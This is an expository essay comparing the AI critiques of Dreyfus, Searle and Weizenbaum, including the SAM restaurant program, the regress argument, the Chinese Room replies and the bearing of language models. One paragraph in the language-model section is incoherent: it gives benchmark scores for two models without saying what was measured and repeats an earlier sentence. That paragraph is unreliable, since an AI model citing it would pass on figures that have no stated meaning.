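# Hubert Dreyfus, John Searle and Joseph Weizenbaum: three critiques of artificial intelligence compared

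## Three critics of early artificial intelligence and how they are usually grouped

Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017), Joseph Weizenbaum (1923–2008) and John Searle (1932–2025) were prominent early critics of artificial intelligence (AI), the effort to make computers do things that require intelligence when people do them. Dreyfus and Searle were philosophers, and Weizenbaum was a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They published their main works on AI between 1965 and 1980. Writers often mention them together, although they objected to different things.

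Dreyfus argued that programs built from facts and rules would fail to behave intelligently. Searle argued that no program would understand anything merely by running, however well it behaved. Weizenbaum argued that people should not give certain tasks to computers, however capable computers become. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

### Symbolic AI and its early promises

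Researchers announced the field of artificial intelligence at a conference at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire in 1956. From the late 1950s to the 1980s, most researchers in the field practised what is now called symbolic AI, writing programs that apply explicit rules to symbols standing for facts. In *Hubert Dreyfus*, Brey (2001) reconstructs the reasoning behind this approach. On this view, thinking is information processing: a person or a machine takes in information, works on it and responds. The information needs some form inside the system, which researchers called a representation. They assumed that representations are more like words than like pictures. The word "dog" does not look like a dog, but words can stand for abstract things, and a limited number of them can form endlessly many sentences. The system handles its symbols by rules that depend only on their form, so a computer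 can replace the symbol "dog" with another symbol without understanding what the word means.

Philosophers call the form of symbols and the rules for handling them syntax, and they call what the symbols mean semantics. Symbolic AI depended on the hope that programmers could choose syntactic rules whose output would also make sense. A pocket calculator does this for arithmetic. Its circuits respond only to electrical patterns, but its answers about numbers are correct. Researchers wanted programs to do the same with stories, plans and conversation.

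Early results encouraged AI researchers. According to Brey, a program played chess at a novice's level in 1956, and in 1964 a program called STUDENT solved algebra word problems. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1965 that by 1985 computers would be able to do any task a human could. Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, predicted in 1967 that the field would reach all its important goals within a generation. The US Department of Defense helped fund the work.

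Researchers disagreed about what success would prove. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell meant their programs as models of how people think. Minsky claimed only that his work revealed the general properties of intelligent processes. The difference matters for Searle, who attacked the stronger claim.

A neural network adjusts numerical connection strengths from examples, and nobody writes rules about the subject into it. To make a symbolic program recognise dogs, a programmer has to specify what distinguishes a dog, whereas a neural network needs many pictures with the right answers and a general procedure that changes the connection strengths until its answers improve. The finished network need not contain anything that corresponds to a statement such as "dogs have four legs". The programs available to the three critics in the 1960s and 1970s were overwhelmingly symbolic.

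### How a script program answers a question

All three critics discussed the work of the Yale computer scientist Roger Schank, so the family of symbolic programs he developed makes a convenient common example. Schank wanted programs that could understand stories. Stories leave most things out, and readers supply the rest from what they know about ordinary life. In *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge*, Schank and Abelson (1975) proposed storing that knowledge in scripts. A script describes a typical sequence of events, such as a restaurant meal. Their program SAM (Script Applier Mechanism) used scripts to answer questions.

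Lehnert, in *What Makes SAM Run?*, a paper from the same group at Yale, gives a story that SAM processed. John goes to a restaurant, where the hostess seats him and gives him a menu. A waiter comes, John orders lobster, and the food arrives quickly. John leaves a large tip and goes. The text never mentions that John ate anything. To the question of what John ate, SAM nevertheless printed "Lobster". In outline, it got there like this:

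1. The program translates each sentence into a standard notation for actions. "John went into the restaurant" and "John walked into the restaurant" come out alike, as a person moving himself inside a restaurant.
2. That pattern matches the opening of the restaurant script, so the program loads the script. It contains the expected events (sitting down, getting a menu, ordering, eating, paying, leaving) and open slots for the customer, the staff and the food.
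3. The program matches the remaining sentences to events in the script and fills the slots as it goes. John becomes the customer, and lobster goes into the slot for food.
4. Where the story jumps from one event to a later one, the program copies in whatever the script has between them. This story jumps from the serving of the food to the tip, so the program adds that John ate the lobster and got the check. Lehnert calls the result a causal chain: each state makes the next action possible, and each action brings about the next state.
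5. The program matches the question to the eating event in the completed chain and reports what fills the slot for food.

Other questions needed further rules. When someone asked whether the waiter gave John a menu, SAM replied that the hostess did. A plain "no" would have been correct but not very useful. Lehnert's rule compared the question with the script to find the part that could vary. A customer always gets a menu, but different people may hand it over, so the program treated the question as one about who did. For many "why" questions, the program looked up the next goal in the script. For example, it answered that the hostess gave John a menu so he could order.

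Scripts also had branches for common mishaps. Teaching slides from the University of Pittsburgh reproduce a run in which John's hamburger arrives burnt and he leaves. The story omits whether he ate it. SAM's output was that he did not eat it because it was overdone and did not pay because he was angry.

Anything in SAM's answers that was not in the story came from a script written by the researchers at Yale. In 1975 the program had three full scripts, for restaurants, buses and subways. According to the theory, as Bower and colleagues (1979) summarise it, an adult knows hundreds of such routines. Lehnert acknowledged that recognising unusual events was a problem "far from resolved". She asked how a program could know that smoke coming from a wall is strange, while smoke from an open barbecue pit in a steak house is fine. This problem was central to Dreyfus's critique, but Searle's argument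 would stand even if Schank's group had solved it.

### The critics and their main works

Dreyfus came to AI through his students at MIT, where he was teaching theories of knowledge and perception in the early 1960s. They told him that Minsky's laboratory was about to make those theories obsolete. His brother Stuart worked with computers at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and RAND hired Dreyfus to assess the work of Newell and Simon. In his report, "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", he granted that Newell and Simon had shown computers solving certain kinds of problem, but he found no evidence that they had learned anything about intelligence. RAND released the report in 1965 over Newell and Simon's objections, and Brey describes it as the first detailed critique of AI to appear. AI researchers took it badly. Papert (1968) replied in an MIT memo, *The Artificial Intelligence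 of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*.

Dreyfus developed the case in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), which he revised in 1979 and again in 1992, when it became *What Computers Still Can't Do*. He wrote *Mind Over Machine* (1986) with his brother. In all of these he started from phenomenology, the philosophical tradition that begins with a careful description of experience. He drew above all on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, from whom he took the view that people mostly get around in the world by skill, without consulting rules. This was an unusual source for an argument about computers, and it led him to specific conclusions about what programs would fail to do.

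Weizenbaum had himself written one of the field's showpieces, ELIZA, a program of the mid-1960s that held typed conversations in the manner of a therapist. Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, ranks it among the most influential computer programs ever written. People's responses to it shocked Weizenbaum, and in 1976 he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*. The subtitle, *From Judgment to Calculation*, refers to the distinction central to his argument, between choosing in the light of human values and computing an answer by rule.

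The last of the three was Searle, a philosopher of language and mind at the University of California, Berkeley, where Dreyfus also taught by then. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) criticized Schank's program, illustrating it with two stories about hamburgers much like those that SAM handled. He responded with a thought experiment, the Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules about the shapes of the characters. Searle chose Schank's work because he knew it best, but added that the argument did not depend on its details and applied to any computer simulation of the mind, including Weizenbaum's ELIZA.

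In Searle's terms, the man in the room lacks intentionality with respect to the Chinese symbols. Intentionality is the property mental states have of being about something, as a customer's belief that the hamburger is burnt is about a hamburger. Searle held that the symbols in Schank's computer are about hamburgers only for the people who write and read them.

### Two meanings of "weak AI"

Searle's paper also introduced the terms strong AI and weak AI, though later writers changed what they mean. Strong AI, as Searle defined it, is the view that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind and can literally understand, and that its program therefore explains how people understand. Weak AI, which Searle did not dispute, is the view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind because it lets researchers state and test their hypotheses more precisely.

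The best-known textbook in the field, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, uses "weak AI" and "strong AI" differently from Searle. *Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter in an earlier edition, defines the weak AI hypothesis as the assertion that machines could act as if they were intelligent, and the strong AI hypothesis as the assertion that machines that do so are actually thinking. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* follows the textbook's usage, but its *Chinese Room Argument* article follows Searle's. An Open University course page headed *Weak artificial intelligence* quotes Searle's definition but then describes a practical engineering discipline, which doesn't match that definition.

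Weak AI could succeed in either sense without succeeding in the other. A researcher could use a computer to test a theory of memory, and learn a good deal, without the machine ever acting intelligently. That would be a success in Searle's sense but would leave the textbook's hypothesis open. Conversely, engineers could build a machine that does everything a person can do by methods from which psychologists learn nothing. The textbook's version of strong AI also omits the claim about explaining human thought, which was half of what Searle set out to refute.

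In his 1980 paper, Searle accepted AI as a research tool, so the common summary that he accepted weak AI needs some care. He also supposed, for the sake of argument, that a program could answer as well as a native speaker, which is different from predicting it. Dreyfus's main target was weak AI in the textbook's sense, at least for symbolic programs.

### Where textbooks and courses put them

A chapter in an earlier edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook separates the questions of whether machines can act intelligently, whether they would really be thinking, and whether people ought to build them. Dreyfus appears under the first as the main proponent of the "argument from informality", the claim that no set of rules can capture human behaviour. Russell and Norvig reply that his critique is directed at one way of programming computers, not at computers in general. Searle appears under the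 second question, and Weizenbaum's objection belongs under the third, where the chapter lists worries such as people losing their sense of being unique and a loss of accountability.

The fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* keeps the division but gives ethics far more space. According to the table of contents, about three pages cover the limits of AI, two cover whether machines can really think, and nineteen cover ethics.

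Teachers with less room tend to leave out one of these critics. In lecture notes on criticisms of AI, Ireson-Paine (1996) grouped Searle and Dreyfus with the physicist Roger Penrose as "grander criticisms". Bullinaria (2003), in *Limitations and Misconceptions of AI*, has the same three and adds the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that minds are not machines. Neither outline has a heading for Weizenbaum. Müller's *Philosophy of AI* suggests a reason. It lists Turing, Wiener, Dreyfus, Dennett and Searle as authors whom philosophers of AI traditionally discuss, and leaves ethics, where Weizenbaum's moral case would belong, to a separate chapter of the same handbook.

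Dreyfus and Searle are not always easy to group together either. Rapaport's *Will AI Succeed?* lists both in its contents under "biological arguments" against AI's success. The heading suits Searle, who held that a thinking machine would need causal powers equal to those of a brain, but it suits Dreyfus less well because he started from what skilled activity is like for the person doing it.

Gent's (2000) lecture in *Artificial Intelligence* at the University of St Andrews covered Lucas, Searle and Weizenbaum, in that order, but not Dreyfus. Two of its slides show how hard Weizenbaum is to classify. The slide *Strong AI and Weak AI* lists Lucas and Searle as attacking strong AI and Weizenbaum as attacking "all AI". A later slide, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, describes Weizenbaum as attacking only the use of AI programs in some situations, not the possibility of AI. The later slide is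 more accurate. "All AI" is right only in the sense that his objection does not depend on whether the machine understands anything.

A looser label, "humanist critics", fits all three men because each defended something human against a claim made for computers. Dreyfus defended skill, Searle defended understanding, and Weizenbaum defended moral choice. "Outside critics" is a worse label because Weizenbaum worked in the field. He was an MIT professor who had written a famous program, and Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* describes him as often at odds with his "fellow pioneers in the field".

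Either label can also obscure the fact that only Dreyfus said what a kind of program would be unable to do. A working program of that kind could therefore refute his argument but not the other two. Searle made no forecast about performance. In his thought experiment, the answers that come out of the room are already as good as a native speaker's, and he still denies that anyone or anything in it understands Chinese. Weizenbaum's objection applies even to computers that work well.

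## Dreyfus on intelligent behaviour, Searle on understanding

Lehnert used the example of smoke in a steak house to ask how a program could tell the strange from the normal. Dreyfus thought no set of rules would be enough. He gave his reasons in an introduction to the 1979 edition of his book, and reprinted that introduction after a new one in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992).

### The regress argument

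The argument, which Dreyfus said owed a lot to Ludwig Wittgenstein, goes roughly like this:

1. When someone describes human behaviour as rule-following, each rule holds only "everything else being equal".
2. Nobody can fully spell out what that phrase covers in a given situation. The rules that would spell it out hold only with everything else equal too, so they need further rules, and so on without end.
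3. People cope with ordinary situations all the same. At some point they must be relying on something other than another rule.
4. They rely on a background of skills, moods and concerns, which they acquired through practice and training and never had to state as facts.
5. A program built from facts and rules has no such background, and adding more facts and rules only restarts the regress.

Dreyfus's example was a children's story by Eugene Charniak, a student of Minsky's who was working on story understanding in 1972. It is Jack's birthday, and Penny and Janet go to a store for presents. Janet decides on a kite. Penny tells her not to, because Jack already has a kite and will make her take it back. A reader sees that "it" is the new kite. A program that picks the last kite mentioned would choose the one Jack already owns. To choose correctly, the program needs to know something about presents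 and shops.

Seymour Papert and Ira Goldstein, also at MIT, described how Charniak's program would supply this knowledge. The word "birthday" would call up stored expectations, such as that guests bring presents and that a present sometimes has to be returned. The program would have to add facts the story leaves out, such as that someone who has a thing does not want another.

As it stands, the rule is false, because people who have dollar bills, cookies or marbles are usually glad to have more. Papert and Goldstein responded by treating the rule as a default and taking the exceptions from the text. But a story about marbles would not mention that a child can use more than one, because every reader knows it. The programmer therefore has to list the exceptions, and then the exceptions to those. One cookie is plenty if it is three feet across, and a thousand marbles are too many for a normal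 child. Even these further exceptions fail if the child is, in Dreyfus's words, "a cookie monster or a marble freak".

Papert and Goldstein also assumed that most situations resemble earlier ones closely enough for programmers to analyse them in advance. Dreyfus replied that the program would still have to decide which stored situation the present one resembles. Well-dressed babies and new toys, for example, could mean a birthday party or a beauty contest. Even a description of the most stereotyped party has to include what normally happens there, which brings the regress back.

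Terry Winograd, a computer scientist at Stanford, was trying a more flexible approach, in which the context would determine which features mattered. Dreyfus thought this was circular, because the program would have to pick out the relevant features to recognise the context, but could tell which features were relevant only once it had recognised the context.

Dreyfus argued that people avoid both problems because they are always already in a situation. Someone reading about Jack has wanted things and been disappointed, and needs no rule about kites to imagine getting a second one. Dreyfus compared this with swimming, which people learn by practising until they respond in the right way, without first describing their muscles.

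The weak point is the move from step 3 to step 4, because people might store the background as symbols without being aware of it. Newell and Simon defended their approach partly by arguing that nobody had proposed a specific alternative. Dreyfus admitted in 1992 that in 1979 he could not justify his suspicion that data structures could not hold know-how. He credited his brother with the missing argument. Beginners at chess or driving follow rules, he argued, but experts see what to do, and there is no reason to think they still follow the old rules unconsciously. He compared this assumption to supposing that cyclists ride on invisible training wheels. Critics answered that he had described how expertise feels, which does not establish how it works.

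A second limitation of the regress argument is that it counts only against a rule book that covers every case. A program only has to do about as well as a person, and people misread situations too. Dreyfus's evidence that rule books would fall far short of human performance was mostly the record of AI research, which by 1992 supported him.

### The Chinese Room and its premises

Searle was willing to suppose that programmers had solved all of this and that their program answered questions about stories as well as a native speaker. He then imagined doing the computer's job himself, to find out whether a computer running the program would understand the stories.

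In Searle's thought experiment, he sits in a locked room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him how to match characters by their shapes and which ones to pass back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, and the characters he passes back answers.

Suppose the man is given the story about John's lobster. He copies some characters from the story into a blank in the script, then copies lines of the script into a gap in the story. When a certain row of characters comes in, he looks up the blank and sends out its contents, which are the Chinese for "lobster". He has done what SAM did without knowing that the story is about a meal.

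Searle also imagined getting stories and questions in English. People outside would find his English and Chinese answers equally good, although he understands only the English ones. He concluded that a program with the right inputs and outputs is not enough for understanding.

He later put the argument more formally in Scientific American (1990). A university teaching outline, SIUE's *Searle*, lists three premises:

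1. Computer programs are formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of semantics nor sufficient for it.

It follows that running a program is not enough by itself to have a mind. Course notes in the MIT Open Learning Library explain the first premise by noting that a program's symbols can stand for anything the programmer or user wants. The second premise is meant as a reminder that thoughts are about things. The Chinese Room supports the third, since the man has all the syntax and still doesn't know what any of the characters mean.

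Searle held that machines can think, because he regarded brains as machines. He allowed that an artificial machine could think too if it had the same causal powers as a brain. He considered it an empirical question whether something other than nerve cells could have those powers, like whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll.

### The systems reply and the robot reply

The most common objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one component, like a computer's processor, and that the whole system of man, rules, notes and stored characters understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. He added that if taking in and giving out information were enough for understanding, a stomach might count as understanding too.

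Critics deny that memorising the rules would make the man identical with the system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, David Cole and Ned Block both compare the result to two persons in one head. Cole imagines people outside asking personal questions in Chinese, such as "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not be Searle's and would not reflect his memories or beliefs. So if running the program produces someone who understands Chinese, that person is not Searle, and his own ignorance of Chinese is not evidence for or against such understanding.

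Cole's objection shows that "nothing here understands" doesn't follow from "the man does not understand", but it doesn't show that anything there does understand. Searle complained that the only reason to believe in a second mind was the quality of the answers, and whether good answers prove understanding was the point at issue. The physicist Roger Penrose also found it implausible that an understanding could exist alongside the man's consciousness without affecting it. Philosophers still disagree about this.

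Proponents of the robot reply grant that a computer shut in a room understands nothing, and they propose giving it a body. With cameras and arms, they argue, it could learn what a hamburger is by seeing and handling one. Searle answered by imagining the man inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives now come from a camera, and some of those he sends out move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know this. As far as he can tell, he just has more characters to match. Searle also noted that the proponents give up the claim he was attacking, since they admit that handling symbols is not enough.

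The philosopher Jerry Fodor accepted that last point but rejected the rest. He argued that a man in the robot's head may be the wrong kind of link between symbols and the world, but that this doesn't show every link would fail. The dispute depends on where meaning comes from. Around the time of Searle's paper, many philosophers were coming to think that words get their meaning partly from causal connections with things, but Searle continued to tie meaning to the conscious subject.

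### What each argument claims about performance, proof and bodies

Dreyfus and Searle both criticized Schank's restaurant program, but only Dreyfus's objection depended on which questions it could answer. He wrote in 1979 that the program could not be said to understand a restaurant story until it could answer some very simple questions, such as whether the waitress wore clothes or whether the customer ate with his mouth or his ear. If it answered "I don't know", he argued, its correct answers to other questions looked like tricks or lucky guesses. In two notes written before the Chinese Room paper, Dreyfus credited Searle with this way of putting the point and thanked him for discussions that shaped the regress argument. A better program could answer the questions about the waitress, but this would not change Searle's conclusion, because the man in the Chinese Room also gives correct answers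 to them.

Dreyfus and Searle also claimed different degrees of certainty. In 1992 Dreyfus wrote that symbolic AI had failed but had not been shown to be impossible, since "no one has been able to come up with such a negative proof". He called it a degenerating research programme, the philosopher Imre Lakatos's term for an approach that begins well and then stalls on problems it cannot handle. Searle, in Scientific American, wrote that strong AI "admits of a simple and decisive refutation". His argument fails if any of its premises is false, whereas Dreyfus could still point to decades of disappointing programs if his regress argument were refuted.

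The body plays a large part in Dreyfus's account and almost none in Searle's. Dreyfus observed that chairs would not be equipment for sitting if human knees bent backwards like a flamingo's, and that knowing what a chair is includes knowing how to sit in one at an interview or in a bar. In his preface to Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the Harvard computer scientist Anthony Oettinger remarked that Dreyfus saw computers as limited more by having no body than by having no mind. For Searle, who cared about what the brain's physical processes cause, attaching a body to a computer only gives it more symbols to process. Still, neither man ruled out artificial intelligence, and Dreyfus saw no reason in principle why someone could not build an artificial agent with a body out of components sufficiently like a human being's.

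### Neural networks

When neural network research revived in the 1980s, Dreyfus welcomed it. Networks gave him the alternative that Newell and Simon had said was missing, because a network can respond sensibly without anyone giving it rules about the subject. He cited NETtalk, a network that learned to read English text aloud from examples of correct pronunciation. Researchers trained it several times from different random starting points and looked for internal features that appeared every time. They found none, which Dreyfus took as support for his view that skilled behaviour does not require a theory of the subject. In *Intelligence without representation*, Dreyfus (2002) argued that networks model how experience can shape a skill without being kept as memories. Past examples change the connection strengths, but the network cannot retrieve any particular example afterwards.

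But Dreyfus doubted that neural networks would generalise as people do. Any two things are alike in countless ways, and a network may pick up on the wrong one. He illustrated this with a story, for which he gave no source, about an army project to detect tanks hidden in a forest. The network sorted the first photographs correctly but failed on a new set. It had learned to detect shadows, because the pictures with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one.

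Dreyfus thought that people agree on which similarities matter partly because they have similar bodies and needs. Designers could restrict a network to sensible generalisations, but then the designers would be deciding what was sensible. He had more hope for reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error using a signal of success or failure. He mentioned a backgammon program that had learned to play like a good tournament player by playing against itself. The rules of a game define success, but for ordinary life a programmer would have to write a rule defining it, whereas people can feel how they are doing directly through their desires and emotions. He concluded that a learning machine would need to share enough human concerns and structure, and that this was at least as unlikely as success with symbolic AI.

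Searle had already considered something similar in 1980. Defenders of strong AI suggested a program that simulated every nerve cell firing in a Chinese speaker's brain, with many processes running in parallel. Searle imagined replacing the computer with a man who opens and closes valves in a huge set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. Chinese answers come out at the end, but neither the man nor the pipes understand them. In Searle's view, such a simulation copies the pattern of the firings but not their power to cause mental states.

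This answer is less secure than his original one. In the first room, Searle could report from the inside that he understood nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that with the pipes, the man only operates the machinery, so the conclusion depends on a feeling that waterworks cannot understand. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland thought such feelings unreliable for anything so complex. They noted that no single neuron in a person's brain understands English, but the whole brain does. Like them, the philosopher Andy Clark agreed with Searle about Schank's programs but disagreed with him about neural networks.

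### Language models

Language models, the networks behind current chatbots, provide separate tests of Dreyfus's two claims. The first was that programmers would not produce everyday understanding by writing down facts and rules. Engineers did not build language models that way. In a book excerpt in Fortune (2026), Robert Wright describes how a model starts training with nothing like a dictionary and gets better at predicting the next word until it handles language deftly. He quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that such a system ends up with plenty of linguistic knowledge, "but it wasn't put in by people".

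That is much what Dreyfus would have expected, though it doesn't prove that symbolic AI could never have worked. He accepted in 1992 that digital computers, which follow formal instructions, could simulate networks, so the fact that language models run on them doesn't count against him. His target was the attempt to store human understanding as symbols for facts. Wright's description is harder to reconcile with Dreyfus's position in 2002, however, because Wright credits the models with a system for representing what words mean.

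Dreyfus's other claim, that a learning machine needs something like human needs and a human body, has held up much less well. Language models have neither, yet by 2022, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they could write poems, college-level essays and computer programs, and pass entrance exams for graduate schools and the legal profession. In 1992 Dreyfus thought it highly unlikely that brain-inspired AI would make substantial progress in the foreseeable future.

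A defender of Dreyfus could reply that whoever writes an exam question has already decided most of what is relevant. Dreyfus had always distinguished such tasks from situations in which the problem is to work out what matters. Open-ended work such as research would be a better test, because nobody has picked out the important facts in advance.

Dreyfus thought a machine without human concerns would lack the ability to pick out what matters. The result does not show that the models' weakness at this comes from lacking a body, and the models did have some of this ability. Graded against Epoch AI's standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. In 1992 Dreyfus expected no substantial progress towards brain-inspired AI in the foreseeable future.

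In a television documentary, Dreyfus's opponents brought up Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind from birth and could not use her hands to read braille, yet she had acquired common sense from books that people read to her. Dreyfus answered that she still had feelings, social skills and a body that moved around in the world, and that these might be what allowed her to learn from books. A language model learns from text without any of them, so his answer does not explain how it learns. His defenders can still reply that people with bodies wrote the text. Dreyfus similarly thought that in supervised learning the person choosing the examples supplied the intelligence. Their reply would make human bodies necessary for producing the training material, but it drops the requirement that the learner have anything like a body.

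The performance of language models is not evidence for or against Searle's position. His thought experiment already assumes answers as good as a native speaker's, so a model that gives such answers only makes the assumption true. A person could in principle work through a language model's arithmetic with pencil and paper, and Searle's question about what that person understands would be the same. Chatbots make Cole's objection easier to picture, because they answer the sort of personal questions that he imagined. The Churchlands and Clark, who accepted Searle's verdict on scripts but not on networks, now have networks that converse. But these disagreements are about what the answers are evidence of, so better answers do not resolve them.

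This immunity leaves Searle open to an objection raised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If something could behave exactly like a person who understands and yet understand nothing, natural selection could not have favoured one over the other. It is then hard to see why understanding evolved. Searle could answer that in animals the same brain processes produce both understanding and behaviour, so selection for the behaviour also brought understanding. To test that answer, researchers would need to know which features of the brain produce understanding, and they cannot learn that from a model's test scores.

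## Dreyfus and Searle at Berkeley: what they shared and where they disagreed

Searle had taught at Berkeley since 1959, and Dreyfus arrived from MIT in 1968. According to the University of California Academic Senate's *In Memoriam Hubert Dreyfus*, Dreyfus taught there for almost half a century and kept up a dialogue with Searle and other analytic philosophers. Analytic philosophy, which works largely by analysing language and logic, dominated American departments, and few of its practitioners read Heidegger or Merleau-Ponty. Searle and Dreyfus still taught seminars together. Searle (2005) wrote in *The Phenomenological Illusion* that his understanding of the phenomenologists came mostly through Dreyfus.

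Sean Kelly, later a philosopher at Harvard, had both men as advisers in graduate school. He had grown dissatisfied with mathematics and computer science, and in *Closing the Gap* (Kelly, 2005) he recalls that Dreyfus's and Searle's critiques of AI gave him a reason to become a philosopher. Dreyfus also influenced Terry Winograd, whose work on context he had called circular. In *An Interview with Terry A. Winograd* (Vendelø, 2002), Winograd credits conversations with Dreyfus for helping to turn him from AI to the study of how people use computers.

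### The Background and skilled coping

Both men rejected the idea that the mind is a computer program. Kelly adds that both gave unusual weight to the first-person perspective, meaning how things are for the person who is thinking or acting. Searle's Chinese Room argument depends on this perspective, since he asks what he himself would understand in the room. Dreyfus started from what it is like to drive a car or play chess well.

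They also agreed that people can represent things only because they have capacities that are not themselves representations. Searle called these capacities the Background, which he defined as "a set of nonrepresentational mental capacities that enables all representing to take place" (quoted in Masís 2019, *The Dreyfus-Searle Debate on Welterkennen*). Someone who intends to order lobster, for example, relies on being able to sit at a table, catch a waiter's eye and speak. Searle did not count such abilities as further beliefs, and he thought it wrong even to call them "assumptions", because an assumption is already a representation. Dreyfus (1991) quoted that remark in his commentary on Heidegger to show why Heidegger needed to invent vocabulary.

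Searle's Background is close to the background that Dreyfus used to stop the regress of rules. According to *A Critical Analysis of Dreyfus's Background Knowledge* (2025), Searle recognised both a mental and a cultural Background but gave priority to the mental one, which depends on the structure of the brain. Dreyfus instead located the background in bodily skills and in a person's involvement with familiar surroundings.

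They also disagreed about how much the Background explains. Dreyfus used "skilled coping" to mean the absorbed, fluent way people do familiar things, such as hammering or driving to the office. He held that most everyday action is skilled coping and involves no representation of a goal. Searle held that the Background makes intentions possible, but that every action still contains an intention.

### Computation as something people assign

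Searle later added another objection to the computer model of the mind. He distinguished features of the world that exist whatever anyone thinks, such as mass and photosynthesis, from features that depend on people's attitudes. A twenty-dollar bill would be paper and ink in any case, but it is money only because people treat it as money. Searle put computation in the same category as money. According to Masís, he held that people assign computation to physical processes rather than discover it in nature.

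In the Chinese Room argument, Searle granted that the computer runs a program but denied that this produces understanding. He later went further, arguing that a physical system computes only if someone interprets its states that way. A calculator's circuits pass through electrical states, for example, but somebody has to take those states as digits before they count as adding. If he is right, scientists could not discover that the brain is a computer in the way they discovered that it contains nerve cells. Searle thought consciousness exists regardless of what observers think, so he could not accept an explanation of it in terms of computation, which in his view depends on observers.

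People can't assign computations however they like, though. A calculator, unlike a brick, has to pass through suitable states in a suitable order. A defender of the computer model can reply that "computation" means this causal order, which exists whether or not anyone interprets it.

### Two accounts of a tennis stroke

Dreyfus and Searle disagreed mainly about action, and Dreyfus often used tennis as his example. A good player returning a serve may have decided beforehand to hit it down the line, which Searle would call a prior intention. Many actions, such as pacing while thinking, have no prior intention. But Searle held that every action has an "intention in action", which accompanies the movement and represents what the person is trying to do.

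An intention has what Searle called conditions of satisfaction, the things that must happen for the person to have carried it out. For the return, the ball has to go where the player intends, and her intention has to cause her arm to move. If a surgeon made her arm swing by stimulating her brain, the ball might land in the right place, but she would not have played the shot.

Gehrman and Schwenkler, in *Hubert Dreyfus on Practical and Embodied Intelligence*, describe two cases Searle used to separate the intention from the movement. In the first, a man has his eyes closed while someone holds down his numbed arm, and he may believe he is raising it. In the second, someone stimulates the part of a man's brain that controls movement, and his arm rises without his having any experience of raising it.

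Dreyfus (1993), in *Agir, intentionnalité et être-au-monde*, allowed that Searle may have described deliberate, effortful action accurately, but denied that most action is like that. In Dreyfus's account, an absorbed player has no experience of causing her own movements. The approaching ball draws the stroke out of her. If her swing starts to go wrong, she feels a tension and moves to relieve it, without having a perfect swing in mind. Dreyfus thought that players do represent their goals when they are learning or in difficulty, but he considered it a mistake to assume they also do so in fluent play.

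Searle pointed out that people can normally say what they are doing if someone interrupts them, which suggested to him that they had an intention all along. Dreyfus answered that they may be making sense of their activity afterwards. He liked to cite the basketball player Larry Bird, who said that he often passed the ball and realised it only a moment later. Bird's remark is good evidence that he was not monitoring his passes, but weaker evidence that he had no representation of where the ball should go, since that representation might have been unconscious.

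### Searle's reply

Searle answered that Dreyfus had mistaken a logical analysis for a description of experience. Searle's model was Bertrand Russell's 1905 analysis of sentences such as "The king of France is bald". Russell worked out what conditions must hold for the sentence to be true, and did not ask what it feels like to say it. Searle likewise wanted to state what conditions must hold for an action to succeed.

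Dreyfus had said that a tennis stroke has only "conditions of improvement", which involve no representation and no separation between a subject and an object. Searle took this apart in four steps:

1. A condition is always a condition that something is the case, so it has a content that someone could state.
2. Anything that sets such a condition is a representation in Searle's sense. It need not be a sentence or picture in the head.
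3. The player is an animal dealing with a world, even if she feels no separation from it.
4. She can succeed or fail in improving her stroke, so conditions of improvement are a kind of condition of satisfaction.

Searle accused Dreyfus of the phenomenological illusion, the belief that whatever people do not experience is not there. He noted that a racket may feel like part of a player's arm but contains no nerve endings.

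Much of this reply follows from how Searle defined representation. If anything that sets conditions for success counts as representation, the stroke involves it, and Dreyfus can object only to the word. But Searle also claimed that an intention causes the arm to move, and a definition can't establish that. Dreyfus could accept that the stroke has conditions of success while denying that any state of the player that represents those conditions caused it. The player's experience does not settle the matter either, so researchers would have to study how brains produce skilled movement.

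Dreyfus and Searle had the same disagreement about people in a lift who shift to stand a comfortable distance apart. Dreyfus said that they have no intention to move. Searle agreed that they do not plan the movement and may not notice it, but he thought it was plainly intentional, unlike contractions of the gut.

### The comparison with Husserl

Dreyfus's criticisms of Searle grew out of Heidegger's disagreement with Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology. Husserl explained how thoughts and perceptions can be about things by appealing to contents in the mind. Heidegger, his former assistant, thought this explanation wrongly assumed a mind shut off from the world. Husserl had no developed theory of action, so Dreyfus used Searle's to explain what Heidegger was attacking. He put both names in the title of *Heidegger's Critique of the Husserl/Searle Account of Intentionality* (1993).

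Searle protested that he had learned "literally nothing" from Husserl. He had read the first of Husserl's *Logical Investigations*, found it disappointing and then worked on his own, drawing on Gottlob Frege and Wittgenstein. He and Husserl could still have reached similar views independently. But Mabaquiao (2009), in *Dreyfus on Heidegger's Critique of Husserl's Intentionality*, also argues that Searle's theory is not a fair substitute for Husserl's. According to Searle, Dreyfus eventually conceded that their views were different.

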